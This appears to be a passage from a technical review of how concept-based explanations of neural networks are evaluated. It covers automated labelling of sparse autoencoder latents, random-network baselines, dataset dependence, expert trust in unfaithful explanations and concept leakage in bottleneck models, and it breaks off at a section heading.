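Annotated datasets cover a few hundred concepts, while a sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents. Researchers therefore often use automated labelling, in which a language model describes each latent. To score a description, a language model reads it together with new passages and predicts how active the latent will be on each word. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

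In 2024 Li and colleagues tested whether such scores are reliable by scoring the same concepts twice and correlating the results. They required a correlation of at least 0.9. The language model's scores did not reach this threshold, perhaps because its answers are partly random. Each score also relied on fewer than 100 passages and cost about $1.

They instead estimated readability from the coherence of a concept's top words. Two of their measures, based on how often the words occur together, varied too much between samples of text. Two others were reliable. These compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The better of the two averages the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which is high when the embeddings point in similar directions.

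Three people also rated how understandable the concepts were. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the cosine measure and 0.67 with the language model's scores, so the two predicted human judgement about equally well. The cosine measure's main advantages were that it was cheaper and more repeatable. Li and colleagues tested small models, and today's language models may give steadier scores.

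Later researchers often replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection scoring, a language model uses a latent's description to predict which passages activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports these scores for two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each, using 100 passages that activated each latent and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62, so many descriptions fit their latents only loosely.

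High scores are also possible when there is little to explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that latents from language models with random weights can score about as well as latents from trained ones. The labels can still be correct, since a latent in a random network may respond to one particular word. But a high score can't show that the network has learned the concept, let alone uses it.

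A more direct problem is that a rule can score well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether those words fit the description. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, the software that prepared the tests marked an average of 1.9 words in passages that activated the latent and 3.6 in those that didn't. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the inactive passages had, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models, which read the descriptions, were right 83.8% of the time.

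Chen did not find that the language models were exploiting the marks, and removing this clue left the scores of the one model tested about the same. The descriptions also contained real information. When Chen cut passages at random places to remove clues about position, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations, compared with 0.013 when it received descriptions of other latents. The findings don't show that published rankings of autoencoders are wrong, but they do mean that a score such as 0.84 is not very informative by itself. Chen recommends publishing such a score next to the best score that a rule can reach without the description, and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions.

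### Coherent concepts with the wrong name

Even a reliable measure of coherence can't show that a latent's name is correct. Klotz and colleagues found a latent that matched the COCO label "sports ball". A viewer would call it coherent, because the four pictures that activated it most were all tennis scenes. But one of them showed no ball, so "tennis" would be a better name. If an explanation listed "sports ball" for a picture of an empty tennis court, the reader would look for a ball that isn't there.

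A label can also be too narrow. One latent in the study by Li and colleagues responded to "north", "west", "east", "southern" and similar words, which suggests the label "compass directions". But its top words also included "dorsal", an anatomical term for the back of the body. The broader label "directions" might fit better, but the top words alone aren't enough to decide.

Coherence is a measure of how similar the examples are to each other. Alignment depends on where the concept's boundary lies, so a tester has to look for that boundary with examples that distinguish the proposed name from alternatives, such as tennis courts without balls and footballs on grass. Weakly activating examples also help, because the most strongly activating ones tend to be the most typical and fit several names equally well.

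### Tests with people

Some tests with people also measure coherence. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of four pieces of text didn't belong to the same concept as the others. For concepts found by their own method, ECO-Concept, participants chose correctly 70–90% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% for guessing. They could do this without knowing the concept's name, so the result doesn't show that the name is right.

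In other tests, people predict the model's output. Sun and colleagues had participants classify texts on their own and then predict the model's answers with the help of its explanations. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news articles. However, the explanations remained visible during the predictions and, according to an appendix, showed how much each concept contributed to each class. The model adds up these contributions, so participants could have found its answer by comparing them, without considering what the concepts meant.

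Poché and colleagues avoid this by withholding the explanations during the predictions. Success is then more meaningful, but it still doesn't establish either property by itself:

- **Faithfulness:** Someone who believes the unfaithful "stripes" explanation will still predict 90 of the zebra network's 100 answers correctly.
- **Alignment:** Someone who sees the savanna concept under the name "concept 7", with a few example pictures, can learn that grassland means "zebra". The name contributes nothing to the prediction.

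Success shows that people have learned a rule that works on inputs like those in the test. A tester can find out whether the concept names helped by giving another group the same explanations with neutral names. To find out whether people have learned what the model uses, the tester needs pictures in which the usual combinations don't occur, such as zebras in stables.

A stricter version of the test is counterfactual simulation. As *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. For a zebra on the savanna, they might have to predict the output if the background were a stable. A reader given the explanation "savanna" would predict correctly, but a reader given "stripes" would be wrong, whether the explainer had reported m2, which the network ignores, or k1, which has the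 wrong name. Success on well-chosen changes is therefore evidence for faithfulness and alignment together, but failure doesn't show which one is missing.

Combining tests can help explain why readers predict wrongly. If the explanation reproduces the model's outputs and correctly predicts the effects of edits to its activations, but readers still predict wrongly, the concept names are the likely cause. Readers may also have been overwhelmed or inattentive, so it helps to measure the test's sensitivity, for example by including explanations with known errors. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this design for heat maps. Its four groups of participants see maps that overlap the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

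### Relations between concepts

All the tests so far take concepts one at a time, but readers also expect concepts to be related in certain ways. Someone who sees "oak" in an explanation assumes that the model treats oaks as a kind of tree. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) test such expectations in *Abstraction Alignment* by comparing a model's uncertainty with a hierarchy of concepts that people have drawn up. They assume that a model confuses things it treats as similar.

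The method adds up the model's probabilities for specific classes at each higher level of the hierarchy. It then measures how much the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls from one level to the next. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three classes, which is an entropy of 1.37 bits. If all three classes are kinds of tree, "tree" gets a probability of 1 and the entropy falls to 0. If they are a tree, a fish and a vehicle, the entropy stays at 1.37 bits. The top class has a probability of 0.6 in both cases, but the model's uncertainty fits the human hierarchy only in the first.

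Boggust and colleagues applied this to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, which its creators grouped into 20 broader categories. In nearly half of all decisions, the classifier was confident in either one class or one broader category, but these cases made up only 18% of its mistakes. Most mistakes therefore went beyond confusing similar classes, such as two kinds of tree. The classifier's confusions matched some of the human categories better than others. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty.

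A mismatch can also mean that the hierarchy is unsuitable. The classifier confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which CIFAR-100 puts in a different category because sharks are fish and the others are mammals. They look much alike in a tiny picture, and many readers would group them together as large sea animals. The confusion would count as misalignment for a zoologist but not for these readers, so the tester has to choose a hierarchy that suits the reader, as with individual labels.

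Boggust and colleagues use the model's outputs as a stand-in for its internal concepts, so their results concern how the classifier treats its classes, not the quantities an explainer extracts from its activations. A hierarchy also contains only relations of the form "an oak is a kind of tree", so the method can't test causal relations such as the effect of temperature on colour.

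## Explanations that match human concepts but misdescribe the model

An explanation can use every concept name correctly and still be wrong about the model. For example, it might say that a network marked patients as urgent because they had a fever, when the network relied on their arrival by ambulance. Such errors arise when the explainer takes its concepts from somewhere other than the network's computation, such as a labelled dataset or patterns in the inputs. They often go unchallenged because nothing in the explanation looks odd and people tend to accept reasons that fit what they already know.

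### Concepts from a labelled dataset

An explainer that starts from human labels can report only the labelled concepts. Suppose the 100 pictures for the zebra network have labels for stripes but not for savanna, and someone looks for the formula that best predicts the network's score from the labels. The score averages 1.8 on the 50 pictures with stripes and 0.2 on the 50 without, so the best formula is 0.2 + 1.6 × stripes. Stripes get a large weight because they usually appear with savanna, which has no label. If the pictures also had labels for savanna, the formula would give savanna a weight of 2 and stripes a weight of 0.

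In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, first using labels from the ADE20k dataset and then using labels from the Pascal dataset. With each of the three methods they used, the two datasets produced different explanations of the same network.

One method, which fitted a formula like the one above, explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used the ADE20k dataset, but by plaything and road when it used the Pascal dataset. For "cornfield", the ADE20k explanation included field and plant, while the Pascal explanation included tire and dog.

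Another method, NetDissect, labels single neurons with the concepts that activate them strongly. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the ADE20k and Pascal datasets. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron can respond to several concepts, but this doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreements, because the concept from the other dataset usually scored below NetDissect's own threshold.

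The third method was TCAV. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two directions it found for each of 32 concepts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only about 0.08. Yet the probes worked well on both datasets, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time.

The zebra network shows how two accurate probes can differ so much. In the original 100 pictures, the average activation with stripes minus the average without is (0.8, 1). In a collection where 5 of 50 striped animals and 45 of 50 other animals are on the savanna, it is (−0.8, 1). With a suitable threshold, either direction identifies stripes correctly in every picture, but their cosine similarity is only 0.22. A small step along (0.8, 1) always raises the zebra score, and a small step along (−0.8, 1) always lowers it. TCAV would therefore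 show stripes counting towards "zebra" with one collection and against it with the other, although the network ignores stripes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect a similar cause for their own result, because some concepts are much more common in one dataset than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures.

They tested each method on only one network, but other researchers have reported related problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites their study and a 2024 paper by Piratla and colleagues as evidence that concept explanations are inconsistent and vary widely. Methods that work without labels also depend on the data. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that the latents a sparse autoencoder finds depend heavily on its training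 dataset.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

A network that recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers should be good at recognising toilets and showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this expectation on the concepts that explanations use. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of a standard image network, and compared their performance with that of scene and bird classifiers on their own classes. They measured performance by normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that show the concept above the others, and which adjusts for how common the concept is.

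The concepts were much harder to detect than the classes. For scenes, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. In one explanation, the class "bathroom" had a score of 43.3%, while the scores of its five most important concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

If a concept is much harder to detect than the class it explains, that is a reason to suspect the explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, because a network can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer. Their comparison of concepts with classes also favours the classes, since whole networks had been trained to recognise them, whereas each concept got only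 a linear classifier.

### Concepts from the inputs

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it normally learns from the activations of one layer without regard to how later layers use them. The Apollo Research post argues that it will therefore tend to find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model".

One example is a network whose inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder trained to keep few latents active will learn one latent for each combination, because a blue square then activates one latent rather than two ("blue" and "square").

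The name "blue square" would then be correct, even if the output depended only on colour. But a reader who saw "blue square" given as the reason for an output would think that the shape mattered too. Ablating the latent would not correct this impression, because it removes the colour along with the shape, and the output changes. To show that only colour matters, the tester would also have to ablate "blue circle" and "red square", and find that ablating "blue circle" has the same effect while ablating "red square" has none.

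Activations are transformed inputs, so they retain many patterns that the network never uses. Language is full of patterns that are meaningful to people, and a method that finds these patterns in the activations will produce sensible labels whether or not the network uses them.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The clearest demonstration comes from networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares sparse autoencoders trained on different versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights:

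- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- models whose weights the researchers had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread, either including or excluding the word embeddings at the input
- a control with trained weights, in which each occurrence of a word got a fresh random embedding

A language model then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored its labels. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The two versions' scores differed more for the smaller models.

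The control suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and different words into different activations. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for the word "papers", and a language model can describe it accurately. In the control, a word had no consistent representation, so there were no such latents to find. Chess seems to be different, since earlier work on models of chess games found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because a concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to any single input symbol.

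Some descriptions were also more abstract than the latents. In one fully randomised network, the language model described a latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Its top examples were the town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, so "the letters *Stark*" would be a simpler description.

The labels may still be true. According to the study, an autoencoder may faithfully describe what a random network does, which is simply to pass on the structure of its input. But an untrained network could produce the same score, so the score is not evidence that a trained network learned to compute the concept or that its later layers use it.

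A different measure, entropy, did separate the networks. It captures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different words, and is 0 if the latent responds to a single word. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random versions. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. These are the best candidates for learned concepts. High entropy alone is weak evidence of a learned concept, since the latents in the control also had high entropy but had poor descriptions.

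### Tests that separate trained from random networks

Tests that use human labels also distinguish trained networks from untrained ones better than automated labelling scores do. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared autoencoders for Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. Automated labelling scores were only slightly higher for the trained network, but its autoencoders were clearly better at capturing a labelled concept in a few latents.

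They were also clearly better at separating concepts that occur together. In this test, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The tester then deletes the latents most related to gender and checks whether the classifier does better on a balanced set of people. The random network did better on one test, but Karvonen and colleagues advise against reading much into this, because the test measures change from a starting accuracy, which was much lower for the random network.

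Probes trained directly on the activations, without an autoencoder, were right 94% of the time for the trained network and 84% for the random one. The networks differ, but most of what the probes detected was present before training. This makes sense for tasks such as guessing a profession from a biography, where the words themselves reveal a lot about the answer. Reporting only the 94% would greatly overstate what the network had learned.

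*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making this comparison routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance. The paper recommends running the entire explanation method on a copy of the network with random weights and using that result as the baseline instead of random guessing. In the paper's experiments with probes, some findings disappeared under this baseline and others became much weaker.

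The tester can also randomise only part of the network. If only the word embeddings keep their trained values, for example, the comparison shows how much of the result they can account for. The paper calls beating a random network "a low bar", and doing so doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

### Explainers with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested in two ways whether the explainer has found the directions the network uses. Randomising the network doesn't show this.

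The first test used artificial activations made by adding up known directions, so that the answers could be checked. About 20 of the 3,200 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most common directions. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well from the wrong concepts.

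For real language models, nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues instead trained ordinary autoencoders and three kinds with random parts:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent are random, and only the activation thresholds and the latents' directions can adapt.

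The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of detecting a labelled concept from the single best latent. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Probing | Editing |
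|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the random baselines "match" full training, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But each of these scores comes from the best baseline for that test, and no single baseline in the table does well on every test. Full training was also significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

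Two of the baselines are also less random than they sound. A latent's label describes when the latent is active, which depends on the encoder. Only the frozen-encoder baseline keeps the encoder random, and in that baseline only about 30% of latents had a labelling score above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5). Soft-frozen directions can also move toward true concept directions during training. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept direction perpendicular to that starting value. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions would almost never be that similar.

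The results are still a serious problem for anyone who relies on the scores alone. When the decoder is frozen, a latent's direction is unrelated to the network, yet the best latent detects a labelled concept almost as well as after full training, because some of the roughly 74,000 latents will fit. A probing accuracy of 72% is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. Its three-point lead over the best baseline is more informative. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders don't work.

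### Readers who trust familiar reasons

Experts might seem the best people to catch a wrong explanation. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. The participants judged imaginary image classifiers on three tasks:

- **Chest x-rays:** telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung. The doctors were the experts and the students were the laypeople.
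- **Male and female monarch butterflies:** the researchers taught the difference to the students but not to the doctors, so the roles were reversed.
- **Monarch and viceroy butterflies:** the researchers taught both groups, so everyone was an expert.

For each task, participants saw four pictures, supposedly from four different models that were all 97% accurate. Each picture came with a highlighted region and a faithfulness score. The four pictures covered every combination of a relevant or clearly irrelevant region with a very high or very low score, such as 0.95 or 0.05. Participants then rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

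Han and colleagues call an explanation aligned if it agrees with what experts know about the task. This definition is closer to plausibility than to a match between a concept and its name. "Arrived by ambulance" would be unaligned in their sense, although doctors understand what it means.

The table shows how much the average rating rose when the region was relevant instead of irrelevant, and when the faithfulness score was high instead of low.

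| Group and task | Relevant region, high score | Relevant region, low score | High score, relevant region | High score, irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, x-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, x-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

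In the first two columns of figures, the region changes while the score stays the same. The reverse is true in the last two.

Experts' trust depended on whether the highlighted region was medically relevant. This is sometimes reasonable. If a faithful explanation shows that a model relies on the wrong part of an x-ray, a doctor has good reason to reject the model. But it is worrying that doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher for a medically relevant region when the faithfulness score was very low. In that case, the region gives almost no information about the model, so it should hardly affect the rating. One doctor reported checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which an unfaithful explanation can't show.

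Laypeople's trust tended to follow the faithfulness score, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant, and neither of the two on x-rays was. The doctors' ratings for relevant regions rose more with the score (0.82) than the students' did (0.32), although this result wasn't significant either.

Han and colleagues misreport their significance threshold. They ran 36 tests and divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014, but they report 0.0001. The results they mark as significant fit the larger number. Three of the eight tests of whether experts' trust followed the region would fail at 0.0001, but all eight pass at 0.0014, so the main finding about experts holds with the correct threshold.

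The sample was small, the models were invented, and the researchers drew the highlighted regions by hand. The explanations were also image regions instead of named concepts. The experiment shows that expertise doesn't protect people from unfaithful explanations, even with a warning next to the picture, but the size of the effect could differ for concept explanations.

### How to recognise the failure

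An unfaithful explanation can look sensible, so an examiner has to compare it with something else. Each check below can give a bad result for a harmless reason.

| Check | Sign of an unfaithful explanation | Possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the same network with a second labelled dataset | Different concepts come out on top | The datasets use different words for the same thing, such as "bus" and "autobus" |
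| Run the method on a copy of the network with random weights | The concepts and scores are about the same | The concept is easy to read from the input, and the trained network uses it too |
| Run the method with random parts in the explainer | The scores hardly fall | The remaining parts can still learn the concept |
| Compare how well a classifier detects the concept and the class | The concept is much harder to detect | The labels are poor, or the network combines many weak clues |
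| Change the concept and leave everything else alone | The output stays the same | Another concept takes its place, as when a car stops for either a pedestrian or a red light |
| Show experts some explanations that are known to be unfaithful | They approve of these as readily as of faithful ones | None for the approval, which is then worthless as evidence, but the other explanations may still be faithful |

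Changing the concept is the most direct check, because the others don't measure what the network does with it.

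## Explanations that describe the model but do not match human concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its output from the concepts it reports, so its explanations are faithful by construction, but the values it computes for a concept may encode something other than that concept. Methods that explain already trained models can fail in the same way when a latent affects the output but has the wrong label.

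### Concept leakage

Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment with dSprites, a collection of pictures that each show one white shape on a black background. They trained a model to extract shape and size from pictures that were fully labelled for both and always had the shape in the centre. They then froze this part of the model and moved the shapes towards the edges. A classifier given only the extracted "shape" and "size" predicted better than chance whether a shape was closer to the top-right or the bottom-left corner. The two concepts must therefore have contained information about position. The model had not been trained to exclude this information, because position never varied during training.

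An explanation of this classifier might be that a shape is near the top-right corner because it is large. The arithmetic would be correct, but the reader would conclude that the classifier judges position by size.

Leakage also occurs on familiar kinds of input. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur". Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so these concepts should not help. But if a concept can take any value between 0 and 1, "fur" might be 0.93 for most cats and 0.97 for most dogs. A person checking the concept would count both values as a correct "yes", but the model can use the difference to tell the animals apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another example, in which a model raises its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

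Leakage is most dangerous when people act on the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatments from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training, the model may learn to store information about spread in the number for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also overwrites this information, which changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

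### A score for leakage, and its bounds

Marconato and colleagues measure leakage with a label that depends only on factors the concepts should not contain, such as the nearest corner in the dSprites case. They compare two predictors of this label. One is the best possible predictor that sees the concepts, and the other is the best possible predictor that knows only how common each label is. The leakage score is

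Λ = (average log-probability of the correct label with the concepts) − (the same average without them).

Suppose the two corners are equally common. Without the concepts, the best predictor gives each corner a probability of 0.5, and the average base-2 logarithm is −1. If the leaked information lets a predictor give one corner a probability of 0.8, and that corner is correct 80% of the time, the average is −0.72, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

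In the test data, the hidden factors must vary independently of the concepts. Otherwise an ordinary correlation, such as the one between stripes and savanna, would count as leakage.

Let Ĥ be the extracted concepts, Y the label and G the hidden factors. Marconato and colleagues prove that

I(Ĥ; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G; Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The upper bound means that the concepts can't leak more about the label than the hidden factors contain. In the dSprites case, that is 1 bit, because position determines the nearest corner. If a picture always produces the same concept values, with no random noise, the score equals the lower bound.

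### A reversed inequality

Marconato and colleagues also conclude that if Λ is zero, the concepts contain no information about the hidden factors. This step is wrong. It uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a quantity can't add information to it. In their 2023 preprint, Marconato and colleagues infer from it that

I(Ĥ; Y) ≥ I(Ĥ; G).

But the label depends only on the hidden factors, so whatever the concepts reveal about the label, they reveal by way of those factors. The theorem therefore gives the opposite result:

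I(Ĥ; Y) ≤ I(Ĥ; G).

The journal version, published two months later, contains the same mistake.

An example shows why the direction matters. Suppose each shape is near one of two corners and, for both corners, is equally often right in the corner or a short distance away. The "size" quantity is slightly higher for shapes right in either corner. It contains 1 bit of information about position but none about which corner is nearest, so Λ is zero. If the label were instead whether the shape is right in a corner, the same quantity would predict it perfectly.

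Zero leakage for one label therefore doesn't show that nothing has leaked. A tester should try several labels or, better, predict the hidden factors directly. If the label is the exact position, Y and G are the same, and a score of zero rules out any leakage of information about position.

The rest of the argument holds, so a positive score still proves that something has leaked. Marconato and colleagues also prove that concepts with no information about the hidden factors score zero. Condition D1 ensures that aligned concepts have no such information, so they can't leak.

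### Why concepts leak

Havasi and colleagues (2022) attribute leakage in cases like the cats and dogs to the use of continuous values for yes-or-no concepts, since a number between 0 and 1 can carry much more information than a plain "yes". Marconato and colleagues reply that the cause is a lack of alignment, because a "fur" quantity that depended only on fur could not distinguish cats from dogs, whether it was continuous or not.

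Parisini and colleagues' experiments support the importance of continuous values. They compared three bottleneck models that had to learn two yes-or-no concepts and a label that was "yes" if at least one concept was present. The first was a "hard" model, which learns the concepts separately from the label and rounds them to 0 or 1 before passing them on. The others were "soft" models, which learn concepts and label together and pass on probabilities. The training of a soft model minimises

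(error on the label) + λ × (error on the concepts),

so a small λ puts little pressure on the concepts to be correct.

In the hard model, the values for the first concept were mostly near 0 or 1, as they should be. With λ = 1, they also varied with the second concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, they strongly predicted both, and resembled the label's values more than those of the concept they were supposed to represent.

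Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *CBM-Bench*, a collection of tests for bottleneck models, that soft concepts leak more than hard ones. However, hard models often do worse at the task and are difficult to train. Alshami and colleagues also found that aiming for higher concept accuracy can reduce leakage.

Continuous values are only part of the explanation. Parisini and colleagues list four main causes: concept representations with too much capacity, an incomplete set of concepts, a final stage of the wrong form, and too little training on the concepts. When the set is incomplete, training can improve the model's predictions by using the spare capacity to encode the missing information. A model with a concept for "retractable claws" would be less likely to encode the difference between cats and dogs in "fur".

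Rounding a concept detector's output to yes or no doesn't guarantee alignment either. Suppose a "fur" detector is tested only on animals that have fur. If it says "yes" for 95 of 100 cats but only 85 of 100 dogs, someone who guesses "cat" for every "yes" and "dog" for every "no" will be right 55% of the time. The detector's mistakes have leaked information about the labels "cat" and "dog", even if the detector was trained without them. Parisini and colleagues' claim that hard models can't leak "by definition" holds only if such mistakes don't count as leakage.

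The two accounts are compatible. Havasi and colleagues identify a route by which extra information enters a concept, while Marconato and colleagues state what is wrong with a concept that contains it. Preventing leakage requires knowing the route, but closing one route leaves others open, so checking for leakage requires Marconato and colleagues' account.

### Leakage scores in practice

Parisini and colleagues propose a score that needs only the labels a tester usually has. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares how much an extracted concept ĉ reveals about the task label with how much the true concept c reveals:

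CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)) / H(Y).

The score is the excess information divided by H(Y), the entropy of the label. The overall score is the average of these scores over all concepts.

For the zebra network, the label is the network's own zebra tag, which has an entropy of 1 bit on the 100 pictures. True stripes provide 0.53 bits of information about the tag. The mixed quantity k1 = m1 + m2, which an explainer might call "stripes", provides 0.90 bits, so its CTL is 0.37, which correctly shows that k1 contains more than stripes.

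However, the score does not detect the other mixed quantity, k2 = m1 − m2. Suppose the explainer calls it "savanna". The true savanna concept determines the tag, so it carries the full 1 bit of information about the tag, while k2 carries only 0.10 bits. The difference is negative, so the CTL is 0, even though stripes affect k2 as strongly as savanna does. CTL only detects concepts that are too informative about the label, so it can't detect one whose mixed content makes it less informative.

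A second score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more information two extracted concepts contain about each other than the true concepts do. Parisini and colleagues found that the two scores strongly predicted how models' performance would differ when people corrected the models' concepts, and predicted this better than earlier measures did.

A leakage score can also be low because the model's predictions bypass its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL for four types of model, each trained once. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic bottleneck model scored 0.108. The energy-based model ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so there was little reason for its concepts to contain hidden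 information. Testers should therefore check that the output depends on the concepts before they treat a low score as a good result.

All such scores also depend on how well the tester can extract the leaked information. The definition of Λ assumes the best possible predictor, but a tester has to train an actual one, and a weak predictor may miss leaked information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found on synthetic data that the choice of classifier affected how stable its measure was. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable.

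For models with many concepts, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the least relevant, it adds them one at a time and compares how well the learned values and the true values predict the label. If the learned values of "young" and other nearly irrelevant concepts predict "male" much better than the true values do, the learned values contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

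Alshami and colleagues found that a model can predict both the concepts and the task accurately and still have leakage. They also used heat maps to check whether the evidence for a concept comes from the right part of the picture. The score is the share of the positive evidence that lies inside the region people have marked. If 40% of the positive evidence for "beak" lies on the beak, the score is 0.4. The scores were consistently low, which suggests that many concept predictions depend partly on the surroundings, although heat maps are imperfect explanations.

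### Prototypes that look alike only to the network

Part-prototype networks explain a decision by showing that part of a picture resembles a stored example, such as the wing of another bird. The output depends on this resemblance, so the explanation is faithful. But the network compares activations, and two patches with similar activations may look different to a person. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues on these networks as a well-known example of learned concepts responding to parts of a picture with no obvious meaning. Even when both patches show a wing, the reader can't tell whether the network matched their shape, their colour or something else.

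### Latents with arbitrary exceptions

Sparse autoencoders can produce a less visible mismatch, which Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption in 2024. A latent seems to follow a concept but stays inactive on some examples of it for no good reason, and another latent is active on those instead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a case from the language model Gemma-2-9B in *DECODE*, their paper on a system that helps experts check the labels of latents. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and a different latent was active only on "state".

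The preference for few active latents can explain this. If the "state" latent's direction already encodes that the word begins with "sta", that latent alone can represent the word. Keeping the "sta" latent active as well would make the code less sparse without improving the reconstruction.

Each label looks right when a person checks it alone, because the first latent does respond to words beginning with "sta" and the second does respond to "state". The expert found the problem only by comparing the two latents' examples side by side. A tester who looks only at examples that activate a latent can't see which examples are missing, so the check should also include examples that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

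The exceptions matter when readers draw conclusions from a concept's absence. If an explanation for "state" doesn't mention words beginning with "sta", a reader may conclude that the model does not represent the word's first letters. Someone who ablates the "sta" latent to remove information about those letters will also leave that information in place for "state".

### The "coffee" latent that responds to coffins

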